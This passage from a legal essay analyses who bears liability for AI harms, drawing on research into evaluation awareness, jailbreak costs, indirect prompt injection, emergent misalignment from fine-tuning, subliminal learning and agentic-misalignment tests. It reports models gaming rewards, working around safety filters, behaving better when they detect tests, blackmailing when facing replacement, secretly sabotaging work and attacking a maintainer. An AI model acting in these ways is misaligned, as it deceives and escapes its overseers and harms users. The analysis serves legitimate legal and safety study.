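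A small experiment from November suggests how large the effect can be. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported giving two Anthropic models a task that contained a tempting illicit shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect holds more generally, an agency whose trial runs look like tests will tend to see the lower rate of misbehaviour.

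### What developers disclosed in autumn 2026

Developers report their own test results in system cards, along with a model's limits and known failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that internal monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. The company found no long-term strategic deception.

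Other findings in the card are more directly relevant to deployers. Under pressure, the model was less honest than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system instructions to assert things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. It was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

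In November, the company published a card for the next version. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines one measurement in it, from a behavioural audit. An AI investigator read signs of the model's internal state in each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of the transcripts, and Mythos 5.1 in 35%. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction, so a deployer cannot tell how far to discount the reassuring results.

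Anthropic acknowledges this uncertainty in general terms. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), it argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, as the travel assistant's would, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, and it lists among the limitations that such cases may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

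Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore works on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The company already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is similarly cautious about the whole field, describing many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

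### Should the developer bear the risk anyway?

The best argument for making the developer pay is that it has the training data, the earlier versions of the model, the tools for reading the model's internal activity and the records of how the model behaved during training. The agency has none of these. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, staff noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. They undid three days of training and changed the practice tasks that had taught it to do this. No deployer could have noticed or corrected the problem at that stage.

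The same account suggests that such tendencies have identifiable causes. According to Anthropic, a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour comes from flawed practice tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating or can pass more easily that way. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, which the company's released models did not do to the same degree. The company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in training too long. An injured person who could link such a dismissal to the tendency that hurt her would have an ordinary negligence claim.

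The agency sometimes shares the blame. In *AuditBench*, ordinary chat reliably exposed flattery and self-promotion because the models displayed both in everyday answers. An agency that ran no tests could hardly claim that such a tendency was hidden.

Sometimes, though, a developer does everything a careful company could do and still misses the tendency. Anthropic did not detect one earlier model's inclination to cheat on tasks until late in its training, and a subtler tendency could well go undetected until release. Nobody is at fault then, so a negligence claim fails. A failure-to-warn claim also fails, even in its "strict" form, because it requires a knowable danger. A court might infer fault from the malfunction itself, but that would not help the claimant much if the developer can show how thoroughly it tested. The claimant can recover only under a rule that imposes liability whether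 or not the danger was known or knowable.

Opponents of liability for undiscoverable dangers argue that a company cannot guard against what it cannot discover. In *Beshada*, the New Jersey court gave three reasons for imposing it anyway: a manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries through its prices, liability gives it a reason to fund research that makes dangers discoverable, and jurors are spared a confusing argument about what scientists could have known decades earlier. All three reasons apply to AI. The second is stronger for AI than it was for asbestos, because AI developers do much of the research on detection themselves and decide how much to spend on it. They also decide how widely to release a model whose tendencies they do not fully understand.

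Unknowable tendencies may also be rarer in court than this debate suggests. By late 2026, developers had disclosed that their models recognise tests, that their monitors miss things and that context-dependent misalignment may go undetected. Jurors would therefore have to decide what a careful company does when it knows its tests are incomplete, a familiar kind of question in negligence. If the developer did everything a careful company would do and the diver was still hurt, the loss has to fall on her, the agency or the developer. Of the three, the developer is the most likely to have been able to reduce the risk.

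### Does liability discourage developers from looking?

Ramakrishnan argues that under nearly all of these rules, the prospect of being sued gives developers a reason not to investigate their models' new risks or disclose what they find. This troubles him because society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks. He concludes that liability after the event is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse.

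A known-or-knowable standard could discourage developers from testing. If a developer tests for a tendency to play down medical risks and finds a trace of it, the diver's lawyer will show the results to the jury. If it never runs the test, the lawyer has to prove what the test would have found. Publishing the results adds to the developer's legal risk. When Anthropic explained in August why its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, it noted that it had described both of the underlying failings in earlier system cards. A claimant could quote that candid statement as proof that the company knew about them.

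Developers have nevertheless kept publishing. The September card runs to more than 200 pages and includes plenty that a claimant could use. But the company cites its obligations under a California transparency law and a European code of practice, so it is hard to know how much it would publish voluntarily. Outsiders also cannot tell how many tests a company decided not to run.

Ramakrishnan proposes regulation in advance. Government bodies or credibly neutral experts would make sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks, so that a company could not protect itself by staying ignorant. The United States already requires drug makers to test their products before selling them. But a regulator can prescribe only tests that somebody has thought of, and a model may recognise a standard test more easily than an unusual one. Complying with a regulation is also usually not a complete defence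 in American tort law, so a jury could still see the test results.

Lawmakers could instead protect disclosure. Claimants in American lawsuits may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an air crash as evidence, but they may use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer's published assessment of its own failings out of court but leave its logs and raw test results available. This distinction matters to the diver, whose only evidence may be a transcript and whatever the developer hands over. Protecting the raw results as well would encourage research but deprive her of evidence she may need.

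Courts can also penalize a developer for not looking for the tendency. *Borel* already requires manufacturers to test, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would let a court draw conclusions against a developer that cannot produce its test records. The diver would still have to prove causation, which normally means showing that a proper audit would more likely than not have found the tendency. On the *AuditBench* results, a single run with the best tool would succeed 58% of the time on average, just above that threshold, but far below it on the most resistant models. Repeating the audit would help only with tendencies the tools can find. A court could address this problem by requiring a developer that skipped a reasonable test to prove that the test would have found nothing.

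Strict liability, under which the developer has to pay whether or not it knew of the tendency, would remove part of the problem. The developer would gain much less from ignorance, and finding a tendency before release would save it money. Ramakrishnan does not accept this as a solution, and discusses the perverse incentives while criticising strict liability. Some of those incentives would certainly remain. The diver would still have to prove that the model had the tendency and that it caused her injury, and the developer's own tests might be the only good evidence of either. Punitive damages, which American juries can add to punish a company that knowingly ignored a danger, would also still depend on what the developer knew.

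## Who answers when a user breaks the model's safeguards?

In a jailbreak, unlike with a hidden disposition, somebody sets out to make the model misbehave. Suppose a man is looking for his former partner, who has booked a holiday through the travel agency. He asks the agency's assistant where she is staying. The developer trained the model to refuse such requests, but he gets past the refusal, and the assistant tells him the name of her hotel. He goes there and injures her. He is plainly liable, but he is in prison and has no money, so she sues the agency and the developer. Each replies that he committed the crime.

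### Foreseeable misuse and superseding cause

Their defence is *superseding cause*, which applies when another person's later act is so far outside the risks the defendant created that a court treats that act alone as the legal cause of the injury. A crime can have this effect, but not, under section 449 of the second Restatement of Torts, if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Without this exception, a company that guarded property badly would escape liability for any theft that resulted.

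*Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003) resembles the hotel case. A man paid an online information broker for the workplace address of a woman he was obsessed with, went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that stalking is foreseeable enough that a broker owes reasonable care to the person whose details it sells.

Products liability has a similar rule on *foreseeable misuse*, which requires a manufacturer to allow for misuse it should expect. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a driver who had been drinking drove a Ford at more than 100 miles an hour on tyres that were unsafe at that speed. A federal appeals court still held Ford liable for its inadequate warning, because Ford could expect people to drive that car fast.

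AI developers can foresee jailbreaks because severe misuse, as Ramakrishnan notes, is among the main risks they have publicly pledged to reduce. OpenAI has nevertheless cited misuse in its defence. By September 2026 it faced more than 50 suits over deaths and other harm to consumers, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, brought one of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI argues he broke its terms of use, disguised his intentions and deliberately worked around the safety filters. His family blames the company for releasing the model despite concerns about its flattery and safety.

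OpenAI's defences, as quoted by PC Gamer, include "unforeseeable use". That is difficult to argue when its filters exist to catch such conversations. OpenAI has a better argument on causation. It says that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A user's own fault can also reduce the damages when the user is the one harmed. The companies could not use that argument against the woman in the hotel, because she did nothing wrong.

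She may have more trouble showing that the developer owed her a duty. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts sometimes protect ordinary commerce this way. Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences, even though some buyers will predictably drive badly.

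European law makes it harder for the companies to avoid liability by blaming the user. Under the Product Liability Directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective, and the recitals mention an attacker who exploits a security weakness. The injured person would still have to show that the assistant or the model was defective.

### How much effort does a jailbreak take?

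The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives the broadest measurements. The Institute found a universal jailbreak, one method that works across many forbidden requests, in every system it had tested. For requests about biological misuse, its expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards but more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

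Developers defend some subjects better than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, Davies (2025) contrasted five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A request for a stranger's hotel is probably closer to the second category, so we can infer little about the case of the woman in the hotel from impressive results on weapons.

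In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a method that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These estimates are for a low-effort attacker, and someone with expertise could probably do better.

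Fable 5 also resisted jailbreaks better than the earlier Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own tests. Automated attackers had 400 turns to get help with offensive hacking tasks and could go back a step whenever the model blocked them. They succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, SC World reports. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic tasks.

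The variation in how well models resist attack may matter more to a court than any single figure. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences. Weak safeguards therefore look more like a business decision than a limit of the technology, which helps an injured person's claim.

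### When is a breakable safeguard defective?

Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If incomplete resistance alone were a defect, every model would be defective, so a court needs some way to decide how much resistance is enough.

A court could ask whether the developer had a *reasonable alternative design*. FAR.AI's results would help the claimant, because every weakness it found was of a known type that another developer already defends against. The claimant would also have to show that such a defence would have stopped this particular attack. The developer could reply that stricter filters block legitimate work. In June, Anthropic trained a new filter to stop one reported jailbreak. It blocked the method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. A jury would have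 to weigh that drawback against the harm.

A court could instead look at what other developers do. Industry practice is useful evidence, but American courts do not treat it as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather forecasts because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Normal practice is also hard to identify in AI, because the cost of breaking leading models varies more than a hundredfold.

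The remaining option is a fixed standard, which would tell developers in advance what they have to do. FAR.AI has published one, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. But attackers would adapt to it, and developers might defend only against the attacks on the list. There is also no agreement yet on what to measure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that there is no accepted way to judge whether safeguards work, and Anthropic is still working with other companies to draft a scale for jailbreak severity.

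The alternative-design test suits the problem best because it focuses on the missing precaution. A fixed standard can still help as evidence. A model that cannot withstand attacks its competitors already withstand is probably defective, but meeting the standard should not protect a developer that knew of another weakness. FAR.AI treats its own standard as a minimum and does not certify models that meet it.

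Anthropic's draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. By the same reasoning, a developer could argue that its model did not cause the harm because the attacker would have found the information elsewhere. That is a fair defence if an ordinary web search would have produced the information. It is much less persuasive if the attacker would have got it from another badly protected model, because every careless developer could then excuse itself by pointing to the others. In the hotel case, the argument fails because only the agency's records contained the booking.

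### What the developer and the deployer can each do

The developer can train the model to refuse, run *classifiers* (smaller models that check requests and answers), and look for suspicious patterns across all its customers. One correction by the developer protects every deployer. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government restricted foreigners' access to the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new filter and restored access on 1 July. A travel agency whose assistant ran on Fable 5 could not have made that repair, and would have lost the assistant during the suspension unless it had a substitute.

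A developer can only fix a jailbreak that it knows about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find. A developer that ignored or discouraged such reports would have a weak case if it later claimed not to have known about a jailbreak.

The agency controls what a successful jailbreak can achieve. It could have limited the assistant to the logged-in customer's bookings. The man might still have got the model to agree to help him, but the model would have had no record to read. This precaution takes little effort and works however the model responds. The developer could not have taken it, because the agency decides which data its software releases. The agency should therefore bear the loss if the model's safeguards were otherwise reasonable, as the component parts doctrine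 also implies.

Suppose the man had instead made the assistant write malware and then used it to shut down a hospital's computers. The agency had no reason to offer programming help and could have restricted the assistant to travel. But the ability to write malware came with the model, and the developer was better placed to recognise such a request. Both companies might have been careless, and the hospital could have a claim against each.

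Who can stop a particular user also depends on who can identify him. In a suit filed in April 2026, a woman alleges that ChatGPT helped her former boyfriend produce false psychological reports, which he sent to her family and clients (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). She also says a person at OpenAI mistakenly reactivated his account. A lawyer told the Daily Journal that the reactivation would be much harder to defend than the model's behaviour. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked temporarily and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

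OpenAI could lock him out because he was its own customer. When thousands of people use a model through the travel agency, the developer may see only the agency's account. Unless the agency passes on an identifier for each person, only the agency can notice that one customer has tried forty times to obtain someone else's booking.

### When the user is innocent

Hostile text can also reach the model without the user's knowledge. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to compare hotels, and one hotel's web page contains instructions that a fraudster wrote for AI systems. The assistant follows them and sends the fraudster the customer's passport details. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. The customer asked an ordinary question, so neither company can blame her.

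The fraudster's crime will rarely be a superseding cause, because developers know about prompt injection attacks and test for them. Anthropic measures these attacks separately from misuse by users. In its June system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on an outside company's prompt injection test. But it scored between two of its predecessors on safety tests for programming and computer use.

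The weakness arises because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and no known training method makes it distinguish the two every time. Mansfield's rule holds the maker of a part responsible for dangers common to most uses of the part, so the developer should at least reduce this risk and warn about it. But the agency chose to give one assistant access to the open web, customers' passports and a way to send messages. Removing any one of these would have prevented the theft. An agency that combined all three despite knowing the danger should bear much of the loss.

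If the fraudster takes only money, American negligence law may not let the customer recover it from the developer. She would probably have to rely on her contract with the agency.

### Should developers pay for all misuse?

Strict liability would avoid arguments about reasonable safeguards by making the developer pay whenever someone misused its model. Ramakrishnan thinks this would go much too far. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. He doubts that a court would make the developer pay merely for releasing a model that teaches programming well.

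His reason is that a useful model has *externalised benefits*, gains to people who never pay the developer for them. A developer that bears all the costs of misuse but collects only part of the benefits will restrict its model too much. For example, if it must pay whenever someone uses the model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse many people with good reasons to ask. Under negligence, it pays only if providing the information was unjustified.

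The opposing view is that those who profit from a dangerous activity should pay for the damage. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. An English judge reasoned that if the machine's earnings could not cover such damage, its use should be suppressed. The economist Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise useful activities separately to account for their wider benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentive to refuse a particular risky question. To change that, the government would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which no legislature is likely to attempt.

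He is persuasive about subsidies, but his rule still leaves some injured people to bear losses so that everyone else can benefit. His argument is also stronger for protecting developers than for protecting deployers, because the public would lose a great deal if general-purpose models stopped discussing medicines, but almost nothing if a travel assistant could not write code or look up other people's hotels. A deployer that leaves an unnecessary ability switched on therefore deserves little leniency.

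Ramakrishnan also opposes immunity for developers. He rejects AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng's position that liability should attach only to specific applications, which would place it mostly on deployers. He thinks a developer that failed to install readily available monitoring could be negligent, though judges might need to dismiss weak claims early.

Some scholars would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Courts have generally refused to apply that kind of liability to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. Ramakrishnan also objects that a developer worth less than a trillion dollars would go bankrupt whether its model caused one trillion dollars of damage or five, so strict liability gives it no reason to prevent the larger disaster. A negligence rule does give it a reason, because extra care might free it from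 liability altogether.

### When anyone can download the weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of these protections. Users can train away the model's refusals, and the UK AI Security Institute points out that they can also disable any separate filters. Davies described open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

New York's highest court has considered similar problems with machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though it knew about such alterations, because it had sold a safe machine. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court let a claim proceed against a forklift manufacturer that had designed the overhead guard to be removable. In *Liriano v. Hobart*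 (1998), it added that a manufacturer may have to warn against removing a guard.

Published weights are more like the forklift, because the developer knowingly supplies them in a form that lets anyone remove the safeguards. The claimant would still have to propose something better. The Institute has seen early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills, though it is unclear how precisely this works. Otherwise, the claimant could propose delaying publication, giving the weights only to trusted users or keeping the model on the developer's own computers. A court would then be judging the decision to publish, and would have to count its benefits too, such as independent safety research and more competition.

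If the travel agency runs downloaded weights, it takes over the filtering and monitoring that a developer would otherwise provide. This changes little in the hotel case, where the agency should have restricted access to the bookings anyway. In the malware case, the agency becomes the only company that could have blocked the request or noticed repeated attempts. But if the attacker downloads the weights himself, there is no deployer to sue, and the hospital's claim depends on showing that the developer was careless in publishing them.

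## Who answers when the deployer's changes bring out the misbehaviour?

Most deployers that fine-tune a model want to teach it about their business, not remove its safeguards. Suppose the travel agency trains its assistant on several thousand past conversations in which employees often gave wrong advice about visas and insurance. We would expect the assistant to repeat that advice, but it also starts suggesting that bored customers take expired medication, which no employee ever suggested.

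### Insecure code and malicious answers

Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI discovered this effect by accident and published it in February 2025, and later in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that hackers could exploit, without any warning that it was unsafe. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). It also gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. On a larger set of questions the rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). One answer recommended feeding an annoying husband muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers called the effect *emergent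 misalignment*.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One learned from the same requests, answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data requested that code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the insecure code caused broad misalignment because only bad intentions could explain giving it to someone who had not asked for it.

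The misbehaviour can also depend on a cue in the question. In one early version, the researchers trained a model on lists full of sinister numbers such as 666 and 1488, and it misbehaved only when a question resembled those lists. The code-trained model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the question evoked a coding task. In a later experiment, Betley and others mixed 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, into about 3,000 harmless examples. The model called itself ChatGPT and behaved well until a question asked for that format.

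### Causes and remedies

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same result as fine-tuning on insecure code, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misbehaviour than absurd advice. They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several features corresponding to characters, such as a toxic speaker or a sarcastic adviser. Strengthening the toxic feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They think a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers.

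Other researchers have also traced the susceptibility to the original model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, linked the persona features to web documents about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

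Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of the damage with fewer than 200 examples of secure code, but Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can leave misconduct that appears only in response to a cue. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths harmless conversation. Under 0.4% of its answers on the usual tests were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the system instructions asked for answers formatted as computer code. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code, rather than mixing the two, left a rate of 0.41% with the same cue.

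This complicates an expert witness's comparison of the original model with the agency's version. If the agency's bad examples all concerned visas, the fine-tuned model might seem fine on general questions and misbehave only when a customer mentions a visa. The agency can test for the likely cues because it knows what was in its data, but the developer may not know, particularly if the agency trained downloaded weights on its own computers.

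Both companies contributed to the harm. The agency chose the examples, and the model would not have misbehaved without them. But the model already tended to generalise from bad visa advice to dangerous medical advice before the agency fine-tuned it, and only the developer could have known much about that tendency. The risk has also been public since 2025, so neither company can easily claim it was unforeseeable. A developer that sells fine-tuning owes the fullest explanation. In OpenAI's main comparison, the toxic feature distinguished every misaligned model from the aligned ones. It also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before ordinary tests showed any misconduct. A developer could run that check on each customer's model, but a customer with paid access cannot.

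The agency should still bear most of the loss if it could have seen that its training material was wrong. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not produce the effect, and under Mansfield's rule, training on bad data would count as a special use of the part. There is also some doubt about how often ordinary business records would cause the problem, because the bad examples in these experiments came mostly from other models. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on text written by people, broad misconduct appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

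### Training on another model's answers

Checking the data will not always help. Many businesses train a small, cheap model on a larger one's answers, a process called distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that the smaller model, the "student", can pick up traits from the larger one, the "teacher", even when those traits appear nowhere in the text. For example, they instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it produce only numbers. A student trained on these numbers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, against 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A misaligned teacher also passed on its misalignment, even after the researchers removed every number with bad associations. They called this *subliminal learning* and found it mainly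 when teacher and student were the same model.

How much this matters in practice is disputed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found subliminal learning only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model, and mostly disappeared when the system instructions in use differed from those in training. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with matching instructions and in 12.9% with none, close to its starting rate of 8.9%. These limits are only partly reassuring for deployers, because LoRA is cheap and therefore popular, and an agency would normally keep the same instructions in training and in use.

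*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary business practice. The researchers made two versions of one teacher model, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a business goal and one less willing. Both answered the same science questions, and student models were trained only on the correct answers. Students built on a different company's model still acquired their teacher's tendency. In one such pair, the student of the cautious teacher avoided the harmful option in 51.5% of test scenarios, compared with 28.1% for the student of the harm-accepting teacher. Further training in safe behaviour raised the scores of students of the harm-accepting teacher but did not close the gap. The effect was weaker and less consistent with a second family of teachers.

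A deployer in this position has read its training data and found nothing wrong, because every answer was correct. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how to search for an inherited trait without knowing what it is. The researchers train one base model separately on several unrelated datasets from the same teacher, then look for the change that all the resulting models share. Strengthening that change makes the model start mentioning the trait unprompted. However, they have tested the method only on preferences for animals, and it requires access to the model's weights.

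Here the injured person could also consider a claim against a third company, the developer of the teacher model. A claim under the component parts doctrine looks weak, because that developer supplied answers and no part of the finished product. The judge in *Garcia* made a similar distinction for published technology that somebody else imitates. The claim would be stronger if the developer sold those answers as training material and knew of the disposition. Otherwise the loss will tend to fall on the agency, which chose the teacher, or on the student's developer if its model proves unusually susceptible. The agency may not have been careless, in which case it could be held liable only under strict liability.

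### Giving the model goals and tools

A deployer can bring out misconduct without training the model. The blackmail experiment with Claude and the simulated company's emails was part of Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" study, which tested 16 models from several developers. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs in the scenario where the model faced replacement. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

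Those rates are weak evidence of how often a customer's assistant would blackmail anyone, because the researchers deliberately left the models a choice between failure and harm. They acknowledged that real deployments usually offer better options. The study does establish that the behaviour was common across the industry. In 2025 that would have helped a developer, because a claimant could hardly have pointed to a safer competing model.

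It may help less now. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to Anthropic, its models have stopped blackmailing in these tests since Claude Haiku 4.5, after changes that included training on the reasons for good conduct and on stories of AI systems behaving well under stress. If a developer can train the behaviour out, a claimant can point to that training as her alternative design. But the defence can quote that model's system card, in which Anthropic declined to report full results because Haiku 4.5 had often identified the scenarios as tests, and the company did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

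Newer models fail in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six developers to work as agents in simulated businesses. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly undermined it in 11 of 20 runs. Ten other models never did so in 200 combined runs, though many openly interfered without permission. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In a different run of that scenario, it disobeyed his orders and warned the investors. The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates because they were searching for striking failures and tailored some scenarios to particular models.

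They also mention an incident outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains a software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer, who had never used the product, to make him change his mind.

The deployer can usually take the simplest precautions in such cases. If the travel agency gives its assistant a broad goal such as "maximise bookings", access to staff emails and permission to send messages unsupervised, it has supplied the motive, the information and the means to misbehave. It can withdraw any of them, or require an employee to approve messages. The developer cannot see most of these arrangements, but it knows from its own tests how its model behaves under pressure. If it advertised the model for unsupervised office work without disclosing those results, it would deserve a good part of the blame.

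### When does a deployer become a provider?

European law has formal tests for when a business that changes an AI product takes over the original supplier's role. Article 25 of the AI Act applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A business becomes the provider of such a system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on one that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies one; or
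- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, although it must normally cooperate with the new one. A modification is substantial if the original safety assessment did not cover it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of a personnel department that runs a few candidates through ChatGPT. The company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if an employee checks every result.

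The travel assistant is probably not high-risk, so Article 25 does not cover the agency's fine-tuning. The agency is already a system provider, but the demanding duties to document and test a general-purpose model fall on *model* providers. Recital 109 of the Act says that the duties of someone who modifies a model should be limited to the modification, but not how large a modification has to be to trigger them.

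The European Commission filled that gap in 2025 with a threshold based on computing power. Its AI Office proposed in a consultation that a business should become a model provider if its modification uses at least a third of the computation used to train the original, and the final guidelines kept the one-third figure as an indicative criterion. Hacker and Holweg object that the amount of computation is a poor guide to the danger, though they see the appeal of a clear line that spares small businesses a great deal of testing.

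Rough arithmetic supports them. Training computation is approximately proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text it processes. Fine-tuning doesn't change the model's size, so the comparison depends only on the amount of text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). If each of Betley's 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, the whole set would come to 3 million. A large model might have learned from 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be a third of that, or 5 trillion. That is more than 1.6 million times the amount in the fine-tuning that produced the advice about antifreeze.

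Fewer than 6,000 examples may be enough. Tang and Yen created their harm-accepting teacher by training a model on just 22 short scenarios. The share of test cases in which it avoided harm fell from 50.6% to 24.9%. Its scores for knowledge, following instructions and refusing harmful requests did not change significantly, so a deployer that ran only those standard tests would have missed the drop.

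### Substantial modification under product liability

The Product Liability Directive has a separate test, and it matters more to an injured customer because it decides who counts as a manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
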